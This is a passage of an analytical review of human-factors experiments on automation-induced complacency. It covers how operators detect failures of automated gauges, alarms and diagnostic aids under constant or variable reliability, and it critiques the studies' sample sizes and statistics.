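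The simulation does not contradict the second 1993 experiment, because its automation missed every dangerous car in every condition, so reliability never varied. Nobody drove manually for comparison, so the decline over time is evidence of a vigilance decrement, not of automation complacency. The simulation does show that people whose only task is monitoring do not always achieve near-perfect detection. A similar simulation could reveal an effect of constancy if the automation caught some of the dangerous cars, at a constant rate for half the drivers and an alternating rate for the rest.

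## When the automation fails only once

At the higher reliability setting in the 1993 experiments, the automation missed 12.5% of malfunctions, so the operator had to catch one about every five minutes. Few people would keep using an engine monitor that unreliable, so one criticism is that the experiments measured how people supervise faulty equipment, and the results may not apply to automation that works for months without a fault. But more reliable automation might make monitoring even worse, because operators who rarely see a failure have less reason to look for one.

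Very reliable automation produces too few failures to measure each operator's detection rate well. Researchers can instead let the automation fail once and count how many operators notice. Each operator then contributes only a yes or a no, so an experimenter comparing two separate groups would need about 50 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 83% to 58% in the proportion who notice.

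An experiment with one failure also can't compare constant with variable reliability. The automation detects every malfunction until it fails, so its reliability is constant up to that point. Experimenters can still vary the operator's other tasks, the time of the failure and the operator's previous experience.

### One failure in half an hour

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested 36 people in three groups. The first group had the three flight tasks: tracking, fuel management and gauge monitoring. The second had only the gauges to monitor. The third only had to tell apart squares of different sizes on a much simpler display. Everyone practised by hand and later completed two 30-minute sessions with automation that failed once per session, either early or late.

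All three groups detected fewer failures with automation than they had detected malfunctions during practice. The counts below assume 12 people in each group, which gives 24 sessions per group.

| Task | Detected in manual practice | Detected with automation | Sessions in which people detected the failure | Sessions expected at the practice rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three flight tasks | 83% | 58% | 14 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
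| Gauges alone | 100% | 88% | 21 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Square sizes | 83% | 42% | 10 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

The drop amounts to just six sessions for people with three tasks and three sessions for people with only the gauges. If two people in the three-task group had caught the failure in both sessions instead of missing it in both, that group's rate would have been 75%, not 58%. If all 24 sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% would run from about 37% to 78%. They were not independent, because each person contributed two, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

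Comparing three tasks with gauges alone comes closest to the 1993 experiments, because both groups watched the same kind of display. People with the gauges alone caught the failure in seven more sessions. An exact test on those counts, again treating the sessions as independent, gives a p-value of 0.049. This experiment by itself is therefore only modest evidence that the other tasks made people miss the failure. The result is easier to believe because the 1993 experiments had already found a much larger difference in the same direction.

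People were also more likely to miss a failure late in a session than early. With the gauges alone, they missed only about three failures altogether, so if half of the failures came early, the early and late rates could have differed by no more than 25 percentage points. The difference could have been larger in the three-task group, but chance could easily produce a moderate one. If that group's 14 detections comprised nine of 12 early failures and five of 12 late ones, the gap would be 33 points but would not be significant. The split would have to be at least ten to four to reach significance.

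Poorer detection late in the session could reflect an ordinary vigilance decrement or growing reliance on automation that had worked perfectly until then. To separate these explanations, some people would have to monitor for half an hour without automation and try to detect a single malfunction that occurs either early or late in the session.

### Missed failures without competing tasks

The group judging squares had nothing else to do, but it detected the fewest failures, so people can miss automation failures even without competing tasks. Detection was near perfect in the single-task experiment of 1993 partly because people had four moving pointers to watch and failures to find every few minutes.

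The group's poor result does not show that competing tasks make no difference, because the squares were a different display and people found them harder than the gauges from the start. Detection during practice was 83% for the squares and 100% for the gauges. We can therefore infer little about what would happen if someone added tracking and fuel management to the squares, or took those tasks away from the gauges.

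Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. People with three tasks also started at 83%, and their detection fell by 25 points, compared with 41 points for people watching the squares. The difference between 14 and 10 detections is well within what chance could produce, so we can't be confident that the simple task was worse than the three flight tasks. If it was, monotony is a plausible reason. The gauges keep moving, but a person watching the squares sees much the same thing for half an hour, with only one event that needs a response, similar to the observers in Mackworth's clock test.

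The misses in the square task count as complacency in the sense that people detected less under automation than by hand. But the manual practice came first, when people were fresh, so the comparison can't show that automation caused the decline. The same problem affects the other two groups, but their sessions were equally long, so time on watch alone can't explain the difference between them.

Small groups are a further problem when each person has so few chances to detect a failure. In one simulated air traffic control task, people who were better at detecting conflicts manually also intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed, though much of the variation between people remained unexplained. If chance had put two or three more skilled people in Molloy and Parasuraman's gauges-only group, they could have produced much of its advantage.

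### Harder displays and longer experience

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reported two studies that addressed the criticism about unrealistic reliability. Participants controlled a simulated flight task by hand while watching several aircraft displays for failures. The researchers varied the system's reliability and how mentally demanding the displays were to monitor. They also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to describe the same two studies and places this test in the second.

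More reliable systems led to poorer monitoring, and at realistic levels of reliability the impairment was severe. People also got worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience with them. The sessions in most of these experiments last no more than a couple of hours, whereas a pilot may use the same system for years. If the decline continued, short experiments would underestimate the problem, but three sessions are too few to show where the decline would level off.

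Bailey and Scerbo found that people did worse on the more demanding displays, whereas Molloy and Parasuraman found poor results for the squares, the simplest display in their experiment. The results may differ because everyone in the later studies also had to fly by hand. A gauge that takes longer to read leaves less time for flying, so an operator may read it less often or less carefully. A person with no other task has time to spare, and a more complicated display may help that person stay attentive. None of the researchers tested this explanation by giving simple and difficult displays to people with and without another task.

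The type of help automation gives can matter as much as the amount of work it leaves for people. In another air traffic control simulation, 192 people used automation that failed only once. Some had an aid that highlighted aircraft in or near conflict, but resolved the conflicts themselves. Others had automation that resolved conflicts for them, and the rest had both. The table compares the other groups with people who had only the resolving automation, which failed for them.

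| Automation provided | Part that failed | Share of people who missed the failure, compared with resolving automation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |

People who still had working highlights also detected the failure 23.6 seconds faster than those with resolving automation alone. If the groups were equal in size, each had 48 people, so the 42-percentage-point difference is about 20 people.

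People whose automation only highlighted aircraft had more to do by hand than people whose automation resolved conflicts, yet many more of them missed the failure. The extra work did not protect them once they depended on the highlights to find the aircraft that needed attention. An unhighlighted conflict looks like ordinary traffic, much as a gauge failure in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery occurs under a green "OK" light. The comparison shows that a single failure can be easy or hard to notice depending on what still works, but it does not show how these people would have done without any automation.

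### An emergency on an automated highway

Drivers may also fail to act when the automation stops controlling their speed. In *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the Automated Highway System*, De Waard and three colleagues (1999) studied a proposed system in which cars would drive themselves in closely spaced lines. Twenty people drove both a normal car and an automated one in a simulator. On the automated drives, they either led the line or drove one second or a quarter of a second behind another car.

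In a special version of the drive at the head of the line, the automation failed and the driver had to take control of the speed to avoid coming within 10 centimetres of another vehicle. Ten of the 20 drivers did not respond. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion who did not respond runs from about 27% to 73%, but even 27% would be alarming on a road.

These drivers had no tracking or fuel task to distract them, so the result fits the finding from the squares that people can fail without competing tasks. It is less clear that the drivers failed to notice anything. After the drives, people rated the emergency as the riskiest condition, so at least some of them knew something had gone wrong. A driver might have seen the gap closing and waited for the car to brake. Someone watching the gauges can press a key with no downside, whereas a driver has to decide whether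 to override a system that is supposed to be in control. Not responding is therefore weaker evidence of poor monitoring in the car than at the gauges.

The experiment also had no manual version of the emergency. Drivers controlling their own speed would not normally need to detect a speed-control failure. Participants reported less mental effort under automation and their heart rates indicated lower activation, but this does not show that low effort caused the failures to respond.

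An experiment with 20 airline pilots did compare automation with manual flying. In a moving simulator, each pilot faced two gradual problems, an engine failure and a build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once with automation. Other scenarios in between made the problems less predictable. Pilots detected the ice slightly sooner when flying by hand, but the difference was only marginally significant, and detection of the engine failure did not differ significantly. The test differs from the gauge experiments because the problems were faults in the aircraft, not failures of the automation to report a fault. It gives only weak evidence that automation slows the detection of rare faults, which is a reason not to assume that automation causes every missed fault in an automated vehicle.

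### The first-failure effect

The *first-failure effect* is people's tendency to respond worse to an automation's first failure than to later ones. A NASA lecture on automation attributes it to the first failure being totally unexpected. If this is right, averages over many failures could overstate how well people respond to the first, which matters most. A person in the constant-high half of the 1993 experiment met 20 failures in the first ten blocks, so the response to the first one made up a twentieth of that person's score.

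The clearest evidence comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), in which 24 engineering students used an automated aid that warned of faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system and suggested how to repair them. The students also had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol when it appeared, so this was a multitask condition. Most of the system's readings were hidden until the students clicked on them, and each then stayed visible for only ten seconds.

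The researchers had trained all the students to find and repair faults by hand, and told them that the aid could fail and that they should check it. In training with the aid, half of the students saw it miss two of ten faults, and the others saw it detect all ten. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid detected the first nine faults and missed the tenth. It then detected two more and missed the thirteenth. The researchers counted a failure as missed if the student had not reported the fault before a reading went beyond the outer limit of its range.

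| Earlier experience | Missed the first failure in the test | Missed the second failure in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Only a warning that the aid could fail | 80% | 22.2% |
| A warning and two failures in training | 18.2% | 18.2% |

For the students who had only been warned, the tenth fault was the first they had known the aid to miss. Most did not find it in time, but most found the thirteenth, which the aid also missed. Faults came about seven minutes apart on average, so this improvement took roughly 20 minutes. Tiredness can't explain it, since that would have made the later failure harder to catch. The second failure doesn't seem to have been easier either, because the students who had met failures in training did equally well on both.

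The counts are very small. The percentages for students with only a warning fit eight of ten people and then two of nine, while 18.2% fits two of 11. The researchers analysed 23 students after excluding one, so two people must be missing from the first comparison and three from the second. The difference at the first failure is still significant. Even if both people missing from the first comparison were warned students who caught the failure, eight of 12 would have missed it, still far above two of 11.

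Surprise may not affect how often people check the automation. Bahner and colleagues found that students who had met failures in training checked more readings when the aid reported no fault, about 19 a minute compared with 14. But students who caught the first failure in the test had not checked significantly more than those who missed it. The sample was too small to rule out a link between checking and catching the failure. Some students may also have opened the right display but not recognised the fault because they did not expect one.

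A larger experiment found a similar effect for wrong advice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* (2010) tested 88 engineering students on a version of the same simulation. An alarm signalled faults and the aid diagnosed them, but at the end of the test its diagnosis was wrong. Following it would be automation bias. This was the aid's first error for half of the students, while the rest had already encountered one at the start of the session.

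| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed the wrong diagnosis: first error | Followed the wrong diagnosis: second error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The advantage of having met an earlier error is just significant (p = 0.049, exact test). It also seems to last, since only two of 22 students followed the second wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones, or about two hours' work. The number of correct diagnoses before the error made no significant difference. Among people meeting their first error, fewer followed it after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, whereas more would have done so if longer runs of success made people steadily more complacent.

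This contrasts with the decline with experience that Bailey and Scerbo found, and with the poorer detection of late failures in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment. The alarm may explain the difference. People who have to notice a silent fault can become less attentive to the display over time. In the spacecraft simulation, an alarm alerted people each time, and they only had to decide whether to check the advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared wrong advice with missing advice as the first failure after people had repeatedly received correct help. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, so results from one kind of failure don't necessarily apply to the other.

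The 1993 results are hard to reconcile with a strong first-failure effect. People in the constant-low reliability condition probably noticed a couple of failures in the first ten minutes, so failures should soon have stopped surprising them. Yet the constant group kept missing most failures for well over an hour.

One possible reason is that a missed gauge failure left no trace and had no consequences for the operator. In the spacecraft simulation, a missed fault drove a reading out of its range, so people had a better chance of learning that they had missed it. In training, the experimenters also told students how well they had detected faults. In the 1989 air traffic control experiment, the gap between the two groups closed mainly because the unaided group slowed down, so its results don't settle the matter. An experiment could test the explanation directly by telling only some of the people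 who miss a gauge failure that they missed it, then comparing how both groups respond to the next one.

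## Repeating the experiment with a central display, with pilots and with more practice

The 1993 experiment found a large difference between constant and variable reliability, but its 24 participants were not pilots, had practised for only 10 minutes, and monitored gauges in a corner of the screen. Any of these conditions could have contributed to the missed failures. Later experiments changed each of them, and other experiments looked at why some people miss many more failures than others.

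### Moving the gauges to the centre

Singh (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, points out that earlier studies had always put the automated task at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks in the middle, so people might have missed failures just because the pointers were too far from where they were looking.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the display. They kept reliability constant at 87.5% for half the participants and alternated it between 56.25% and 87.5% for the rest. Prinzel reports that people still monitored poorly when reliability was constant but not when it varied. An earlier experiment had laid the gauges over the tracking window, so anyone watching the circle was already looking roughly where the gauges were. Singh, Singh and Saha (2007) report in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*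 that position was not the main influence on monitoring in that experiment either.

Distance from the centre is therefore a poor explanation for the missed failures. Singh, Singh and colleagues go further in their review of this research, *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, and conclude that the misses were failures of attention and not of visual scanning. Moving a display can't establish that, because someone steering a circle in the middle of the gauges might still never look directly at the pointers. Researchers would need to record eye movements to find out.

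The 1997 experiment also left out the constant-low group, because the two constant groups had done about equally badly in 1993. This made the experiment smaller but lost the matched number of failures, one of the best features of the original design. The variable group now had more than twice as many failures to find as the constant group, which could account for some of its advantage.

The 1993 evidence that the level of constant reliability makes no difference came from comparing two groups of six people. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later tested 120 non-pilots with low, moderate or high constant reliability and found more complacency when it was high. If they are right, comparing constant-high automation with variable automation mixes the effect of constancy with the effect of higher average reliability. It would be fairer to compare the constant-high group's blocks with only the variable group's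 high-reliability blocks, since each of these blocks contains two failures.

### Pilots

Singh, Parasuraman and colleagues compared pilots with non-pilots on the battery in work published between 1993 and 1998. According to a review by Singh and colleagues, the researchers concluded that pilots were prone to a similar complacency. Pilots might be expected to catch failures that students miss, because they learn to scan instruments while flying. The review does not say how many pilots took part, so it is hard to know how large a difference between the groups the experiment could have missed.

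In 2001 Scott Galster and Parasuraman tested general aviation pilots with a real engine-alerting system in a flight simulator. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, the pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with the system than when they monitored the engines manually. This is evidence of complacency in trained people using realistic equipment. The study compared automation with manual monitoring, so it does not replicate the difference between constant and variable reliability.

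Prinzel did compare constant with variable reliability, using 30 participants. Six held certificates to fly by visual rules, 20 were working towards a private licence, and four had only used a flight simulator program. None had more than 110 flight hours, so they were closer to student pilots than to airline crews. They did the tracking, fuel and gauge tasks in four 30-minute sessions over two days. The constant automation was again 87.5% reliable.

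Prinzel improved on the 1993 instructions, which had told people to focus on tracking and fuel, by asking participants to give all three tasks equal attention. If people in 1993 had missed failures only because the experimenters told them that the gauges came second, constant reliability should have done no harm in Prinzel's experiment.

It still did. Prinzel scored monitoring with a measure called A′, the average of the hit rate and the proportion of occasions on which people correctly did not respond:

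A′ = [hit rate + (1 − false-alarm rate)] / 2

A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.856 with variable reliability and 0.772 with constant reliability. Rearranging the formula gives the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which was 71 percentage points with variable reliability and 54 with constant. The gap of 17 points is about a third of the 49-point gap in 1993. (The two aren't strictly comparable, because the 1993 figure ignores false alarms.)

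It is unclear whether each person in this experiment used both the constant-reliability and the variable-reliability automation. The report describes these as conditions for different people, but its statistical tests fit a design in which everyone used both. If everyone did, using one kind first could have affected how people monitored the other.

A different experiment suggests that pilots can be slow to abandon automation even when it is failing. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes Victor Riley's research on a simple computer task, in which people sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on target. They could hand the sorting to an automated system that was 50% or 90% reliable. When pilots did the task, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. Riley measured whether people used the automation, not whether they noticed its failures,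 so these pilots may have noticed and kept using it anyway.

### More practice

Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman gave participants 30 or 60 minutes of manual practice on all three tasks, compared with 10 minutes in the 1993 experiment. The longer practice did not reduce complacency, which was again significantly worse under constant than under variable reliability.

That is not very surprising, since the constant group in 1993 could already detect malfunctions well when they did the task manually. They failed to keep checking the gauges once the task was automated, and manual practice gives people no experience of checking an automated system.

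Singh and colleagues at Banaras Hindu University in India then varied how long people practiced with the automation itself. They tested 80 non-pilots aged 19 to 25, the largest sample among these comparisons of constant and variable reliability. After 10 minutes of manual practice, half trained with the automated gauges for 30 minutes and half for 60. Everyone then completed a test of six 10-minute blocks. In each training group, the automation's reliability was constant at 87.5% for 20 people and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other 20.

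| | Detection rate, constant reliability | Detection rate, variable reliability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 experiment | 33% | 82% | 49 points |
| Banaras, 30 minutes of training | 39% | 59% | 20 points |
| Banaras, 60 minutes of training | 43% | 59% | 17 points |

The extra half-hour of training made no significant difference to how many failures people detected. The 95% confidence interval for its effect, calculated from the published test, runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 11. For the constant groups alone, it runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 17. The experiment therefore rules out a very large benefit, but the training could still have improved detection by a useful amount. People who trained for longer did respond faster to the failures they detected, and they managed the fuel better.

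Constant reliability again led to worse detection, by 18 points on average. The 95% confidence interval is about 9 to 28 points, well below the 49-point effect found in 1993. Small experiments often overestimate real effects, because only a large difference reaches significance in a small sample. The 1993 experiment had about 12 people in each condition and this one had 40.

Most of the change came from the variable group, which detected 59% of failures, compared with 82% in 1993. The constant group did slightly better than in 1993. Participants were told to pay attention "only" to the tracking and fuel tasks while still responding to any failure on the gauges. This wording may have contributed, but it should have lowered detection in both groups. The test was also half as long as in 1993, when the gap between the groups took time to grow. The gap grew here too. Singh and colleagues report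 declines of 23% to 40% across blocks with constant reliability and 4% to 5% with variable reliability. Both groups were on watch for the same time, so an ordinary vigilance decrement can't account for the difference between them.

The results of this experiment also include false alarms, which the 1993 results did not, and the variable group made more of them. Random key presses can't explain much of that group's advantage. With variable reliability, a failure was present for at most 45 seconds of an average 10-minute block, and there were four keys, so a random press would have caught a failure about 2% of the time. More plausibly, the variable group was readier to treat a doubtful movement of the pointer as a failure, and some of its 18-point advantage may reflect that readiness rather than closer watching.

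A bigger problem is that the constant group met 12 failures in the hour and the variable group 27, for the same reason as in the 1997 experiment. The averages therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from constant reliability and how much from the frequency of failures.

The Banaras group also gave people feedback on their performance in general, rather than a message about each missed failure. Neither success nor failure feedback significantly changed how many automation failures people later detected.

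### Why some people miss more failures

The usual tool for predicting who will monitor badly is the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which uses 20 statements to measure attitudes to everyday automation. Four readers familiar with the idea of complacency helped choose 16 statements from an initial 100. The results from the first 139 students were similar to those from another 175. Scores are also consistent over repeated tests, with Singh and colleagues' review giving a correlation of 0.87 between the scores of people who took it twice. This consistency doesn't show that the scale predicts monitoring, because people can hold a steady opinion of cash machines that is unrelated to how often they check a gauge.

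The main evidence that the scores predict monitoring was Singh's correlation of −0.42, which came only from high scorers, perhaps the 12 people above the median. Dividing the sample leaves few people in each group. It also allows three correlations to be tested, for high scorers, low scorers and everyone, which gives more chances of finding one by chance.

A median split also depends on who happens to be in the sample, so someone who counts as a high scorer in one experiment could be a low scorer in the next. It treats a participant just above the median the same as the most trusting participant. When scores are normally distributed, splitting them at the median weakens a correlation by about 20%, which reduces precision roughly as much as discarding a third of the participants.

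In 2001 Prinzel, Holly DeVries and two colleagues used such a split in a new experiment with 40 undergraduates, who did the three flight tasks in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. Gawron gives these details. *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, DeVries's 2001 master's thesis, appears to describe the same study. The automation's reliability was constant or variable. The participants filled in questionnaires about how easily they got bored and how often they made absent-minded mistakes, such as failing to notice road signs.

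Prinzel (2002) reports in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* that high scorers on the complacency scale who used automation of constant reliability monitored significantly worse than the other three groups, which did about equally well. The difference between constant and variable reliability therefore appeared only in the half of the sample with high scores. If this is correct, the 1993 averages may combine people who are strongly affected by constant reliability with people who are hardly affected.

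The other results make it doubtful that attitudes to automation were the cause. Scores on the complacency scale correlated at 0.71 with absent-mindedness, which means the two sets of scores shared half of their variation, and at 0.60 with proneness to boredom. High scorers on the complacency scale also had nearly twice the tracking error of low scorers (30.2 against 16.0), although tracking was done by hand. If high scorers had neglected the gauges because they trusted the automation, they should have had more attention left for tracking. Perhaps they found it harder to do several things at once, which would fit with their higher workload ratings.

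Prinzel uses the link with boredom to challenge the 1993 conclusion by Parasuraman and colleagues that complacency is different from boredom. They had argued that people who only watched the gauges must have been bored, yet still caught nearly every failure. Prinzel objects that they measured neither boredom nor workload, and that vigilance tasks can be both boring and demanding. The criticism is fair, but a correlation between two questionnaires doesn't show that boredom made anyone miss a failure.

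In the 2001 experiment, people in the variable condition tracked much less accurately than those in the constant condition, with an average error of 28.9 against 17.2. They may have given the gauges more attention and the joystick less, in which case variable reliability would improve monitoring but worsen tracking. The evidence is divided, because neither the 1993 experiment nor the Banaras experiment with 80 people found a significant difference in tracking between the groups.

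The published tests wrongly give 39 error degrees of freedom, when forty people in four groups would leave 36. The main results would still be significant with 36, if the F values are correct.

Confidence may matter as well as attitudes. In the experiment with student pilots, Prinzel split participants at the median of *self-efficacy*, their belief in their own ability to do the task. The two halves had performed equally well on an earlier vigilance test. Constant reliability worsened monitoring of the automated gauges only in the less confident half. If the confident half did equally well with both kinds of automation, the published averages imply that less confident people with constant reliability had an A′ of about 0.65, which is a hit rate only 31 percentage points above the false-alarm rate.

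When the work became harder, participants could hand the tracking task to the automation. None of the confident participants did so, while 87% of the others did, and the others then monitored the gauges better. This fits the idea that competing tasks cause missed failures, although participants chose for themselves whether to give up the tracking.

These results need repeating before anyone relies on them, because it would be remarkable for a questionnaire to separate people as cleanly as these figures imply. The F value for the overall difference between the confident and less confident halves was 248. With 15 people in each half, that is a difference of nearly six standard deviations, so almost every confident person would have outperformed every less confident one. The average difference in height between men and women is about two standard deviations.

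The statements in a newer scale are more directly about monitoring. *Automation induced complacency potential* (2019) criticises the original scale for measuring trust in particular machines, some of them obsolete, such as video recorders. Only 12 of the original scale's 16 scored statements were published, and the 2019 researchers could not obtain the other four. They wrote ten new statements that name no particular technology, many of them about heavy workloads, and tested them on 475 people online.

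The ten statements formed two groups, one about using automation to reduce work and the other about whether people should keep monitoring it. Scores on the first group correlated moderately with the old scale, but scores on the second did not. Only the second group's scores predicted how often respondents said they would check the automation in imaginary situations.

The size of that correlation was, by coincidence, also 0.42. It is based on 475 people, so it is far more precise than the 1993 figure, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.49. But the outcome was much easier to predict, because people who agree that monitoring is important also say that they would monitor. Nobody in the study had to notice a real failure. The new scale still needs to be tested with people who are monitoring automation and can miss its failures.

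### How strong the evidence is

Singh or Parasuraman took part in most of the experiments that reproduced the difference between constant and variable reliability. They worked on the experiments with a central display, with pilots and with more manual practice, and Singh led the Banaras research. Their involvement is no reason to suspect the results, but researchers who share software, scripts and instructions can also share an unnoticed flaw. For example, several later experiments, including Prinzel's with the student pilots, left out the constant-low group.

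The two experiments by Prinzel and colleagues are more independent, although they used the same battery. Both found the difference, but only in about half the participants. A separate group ran a 2004 replication in Toronto, which also recorded eye movements.

There are also fewer experiments than publications. The 2001 study of undergraduates appears in a NASA report, a later NASA summary and apparently a thesis. The Banaras review describes a 2005 study of automation training whose workload results closely match those from the experiment with 80 people, so the two may share participants. Some other studies cited for the effect, including the Banaras experiment with 120 participants, did not compare constant with variable reliability.

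Apart from the Banaras experiment, which had 80 participants, the experiments comparing constant and variable reliability were small, with 24 to 40 participants where the number is known. All of this work predates the spread of *preregistration* in psychology, the practice of publishing hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Preregistration would have been particularly useful for studying individual differences, because researchers could choose among several questionnaires, subgroups and measures of performance.

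A better replication would restore the constant-low group, so that the constant and variable conditions again had the same number of failures. It would also need about 85 people in each of the two conditions, seven times as many as in 1993, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the one at Banaras.

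## How reliable the automation is, as against how constant

Several of the repetitions compared constantly high reliability with alternating reliability, so they changed both its average level and its constancy. Researchers often don't distinguish the two. *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012) cites the 1993 experiments as evidence that people adapt well to changing reliability, and later as evidence that people are insensitive to how reliable the automation is. Both readings fit the results, because people monitored better when reliability alternated than when it was constant, but not measurably better when it was constantly low than when it was constantly high.

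### Four patterns of reliability

An experimenter can set the level of reliability independently of how it changes over time. The table shows four patterns over six 10-minute blocks, each with 16 malfunctions, using the two reliability levels from 1993 as the lowest and highest.

| Pattern | Malfunctions the automation detects in each block | Average reliability | Failures left to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
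| Constant high | 14, 14, 14, 14, 14, 14 | 87.5% | 12 |
| Constant low | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 56.25% | 42 |
| Alternating | 14, 9, 14, 9, 14, 9 | 71.9% | 27 |
| Slowly drifting | 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9 | 71.9% | 27 |

The two constant patterns differ only in their level of reliability. The alternating and drifting patterns have the same average, the same extremes and the same number of failures, so if people monitored one better than the other, the cause would have to be the way reliability changed. A sensor's reliability might drift like this as it gradually gets dirty, and the operator might never see a change big enough to notice. The main experiments on level kept each system's reliability roughly steady, so we can't use them to predict how people would cope with a slow decline.

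### Automation that only misses faults

May, Molloy and Parasuraman reported in 1993 that people detected fewer failures as the automation became more reliable. Even with unreliable automation, people did worse than when they monitored by hand. Complacency was also greater at high constant reliability in the Banaras experiment with 120 people, and the level of reliability also had an effect in the 2004 replication in Toronto.

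An experiment in Berlin, reported in the 2012 paper and more fully in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014), gives more detailed numbers. Sixty-five engineering students did the tracking, fuel and gauge tasks for three 10-minute blocks. One group of 13 had no help. The other four groups of 13 had a red alarm light that signalled 11, 12, 14 or 15 of the 16 malfunctions in each block, depending on the group. The light missed the rest but never gave a false alarm. Unlike the 1993 automation, it didn't correct anything, so after an alarm the student still had to find the faulty gauge and press its key.

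| Alarm reliability | Unannounced malfunctions per person | Detected by the student | All malfunctions detected, announced or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 15 | 75% | 91% |
| 75% | 12 | 71% | 92% |
| 87.5% | 6 | 58% | 93% |
| 93.75% | 3 | 51% | 96% |
| No alarm | 48 | 73% | 73% |

Students with the most reliable alarm detected 51% of the unannounced malfunctions (20 of 39), compared with 75% (146 of 195) for students with the least reliable one. The differences between the four groups were not significant, but the experiment was unlikely to produce a significant result even if reliability did affect detection. If the standard deviation within each group were 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 24-point drop would run from a drop of about 50 points to a rise of about 3. The researchers' test also ignored the order of the four reliability levels, and a test for a steady trend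 would have been more sensitive.

Students with the least reliable alarm found 75% of unannounced malfunctions, about the same as students with no alarm (73%). May and colleagues, by contrast, found that people still did worse with unreliable automation than by hand. The alarm's design may explain the good result in Berlin. The alarm left every correction to the student, so even an announced fault brought the student back to the gauges. Onnasch and colleagues also told students that all three tasks were equally important. At 87.5% reliability, their students caught 58% of unannounced malfunctions, compared with 33% for the constant group in 1993 and about 40% at Banaras.

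Students also estimated their alarm's reliability fairly accurately. Those with the 68.75% alarm put it at 67% on average, and those with the 93.75% alarm put it at 87%. Neither group overrated its alarm, whereas people who overlook failures might be expected to, as the constant group in 1993 may have done. This counts against the idea that unnoticed failures generally explain complacency.

Students with the least reliable alarm compensated by spending more and more of their time looking at the gauges, much like those without an alarm, while students with the two most reliable alarms looked at them least. The increase occurred only when no alarm was on, which is when the alarm might have missed a fault. Over the three blocks, tracking error rose from 118 to 127 for these students and fell in every other group. But they had started with the smallest error, and by the last block all five groups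 were between 125 and 130.

### Reliability close to 100%

Bailey and Scerbo went beyond the Berlin levels, testing reliabilities of 87%, 98% and 99.7% in sessions of about 100 minutes. Their participants monitored less well as reliability rose. At 99.7%, the automation misses about one malfunction in 333. If malfunctions came as often as they did in 1993, the automation would miss one about every three and a half hours.

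That wait is one reason there is so little research at these levels. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) set out to measure performance, trust and visual attention together. They point out that studies rarely do this when automation is nearly perfect, although people will rely on such systems when the stakes are high. In the record for the study's data, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) recommend designing for the individual operator and collecting several measures in real time to decide when that person needs help. This is sensible given the large differences between people in other monitoring experiments, but a system would first need a measure that predicts when an operator will miss a failure.

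### False alarms, wrong advice and announced failures

Other experiments on reliability used automation that made different errors, and some of them measured something other than whether people noticed a silent failure.

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues had 96 people monitor several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. People overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, probably because a false alarm gives them something to check. They also detected fewer errors when workload was high, but the level of reliability made little difference.

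This is the best evidence that the level of reliability might not matter. The sample was fairly large, and each person used all three levels, so differences between people can't have hidden an effect as easily as they could in 1993. But people divided their gaze about equally among the displays, and Foroughi and colleagues conclude that operators by default trust a set of displays as a single system. Someone watching only a 95% reliable display might still monitor it less closely than someone watching only a 70% reliable one.

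In a simulation of controlling four drones, 131 students worked for two hours with automation that was either 60% or 86.7% accurate. It helped with two image tasks. In one, students counted green diamonds among other shapes, and the automation suggested a number. In the other, they told enemy tanks from very similar friendly ones, and the automation marked the tanks it classified as hostile and recommended whether to authorise a strike. Its errors in marking tanks could be classed as false alarms (friendly tanks marked) or misses (enemy tanks left unmarked), but a wrong count of diamonds fits neither category.

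Students with the more accurate automation made more correct decisions on both tasks, by a little over half a standard deviation. Accuracy on the tank task stayed below its starting level for an hour with the 60% automation, but for only about half an hour, in the second half of the session, with the 86.7% automation. Accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes in both groups, perhaps because students could see on the map that the mission was nearly over.

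The score in this simulation counted correct final decisions, so it didn't measure how well students caught the automation's errors. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict the finding that people monitor reliable automation worse. A student who confirmed every recommendation without looking would have scored about 87% with the better automation and 60% with the worse. The students with better automation also agreed with it far more often, but careful checking would also produce more agreement, because its advice was right more often. The simulation shows that better advice leads to better decisions.

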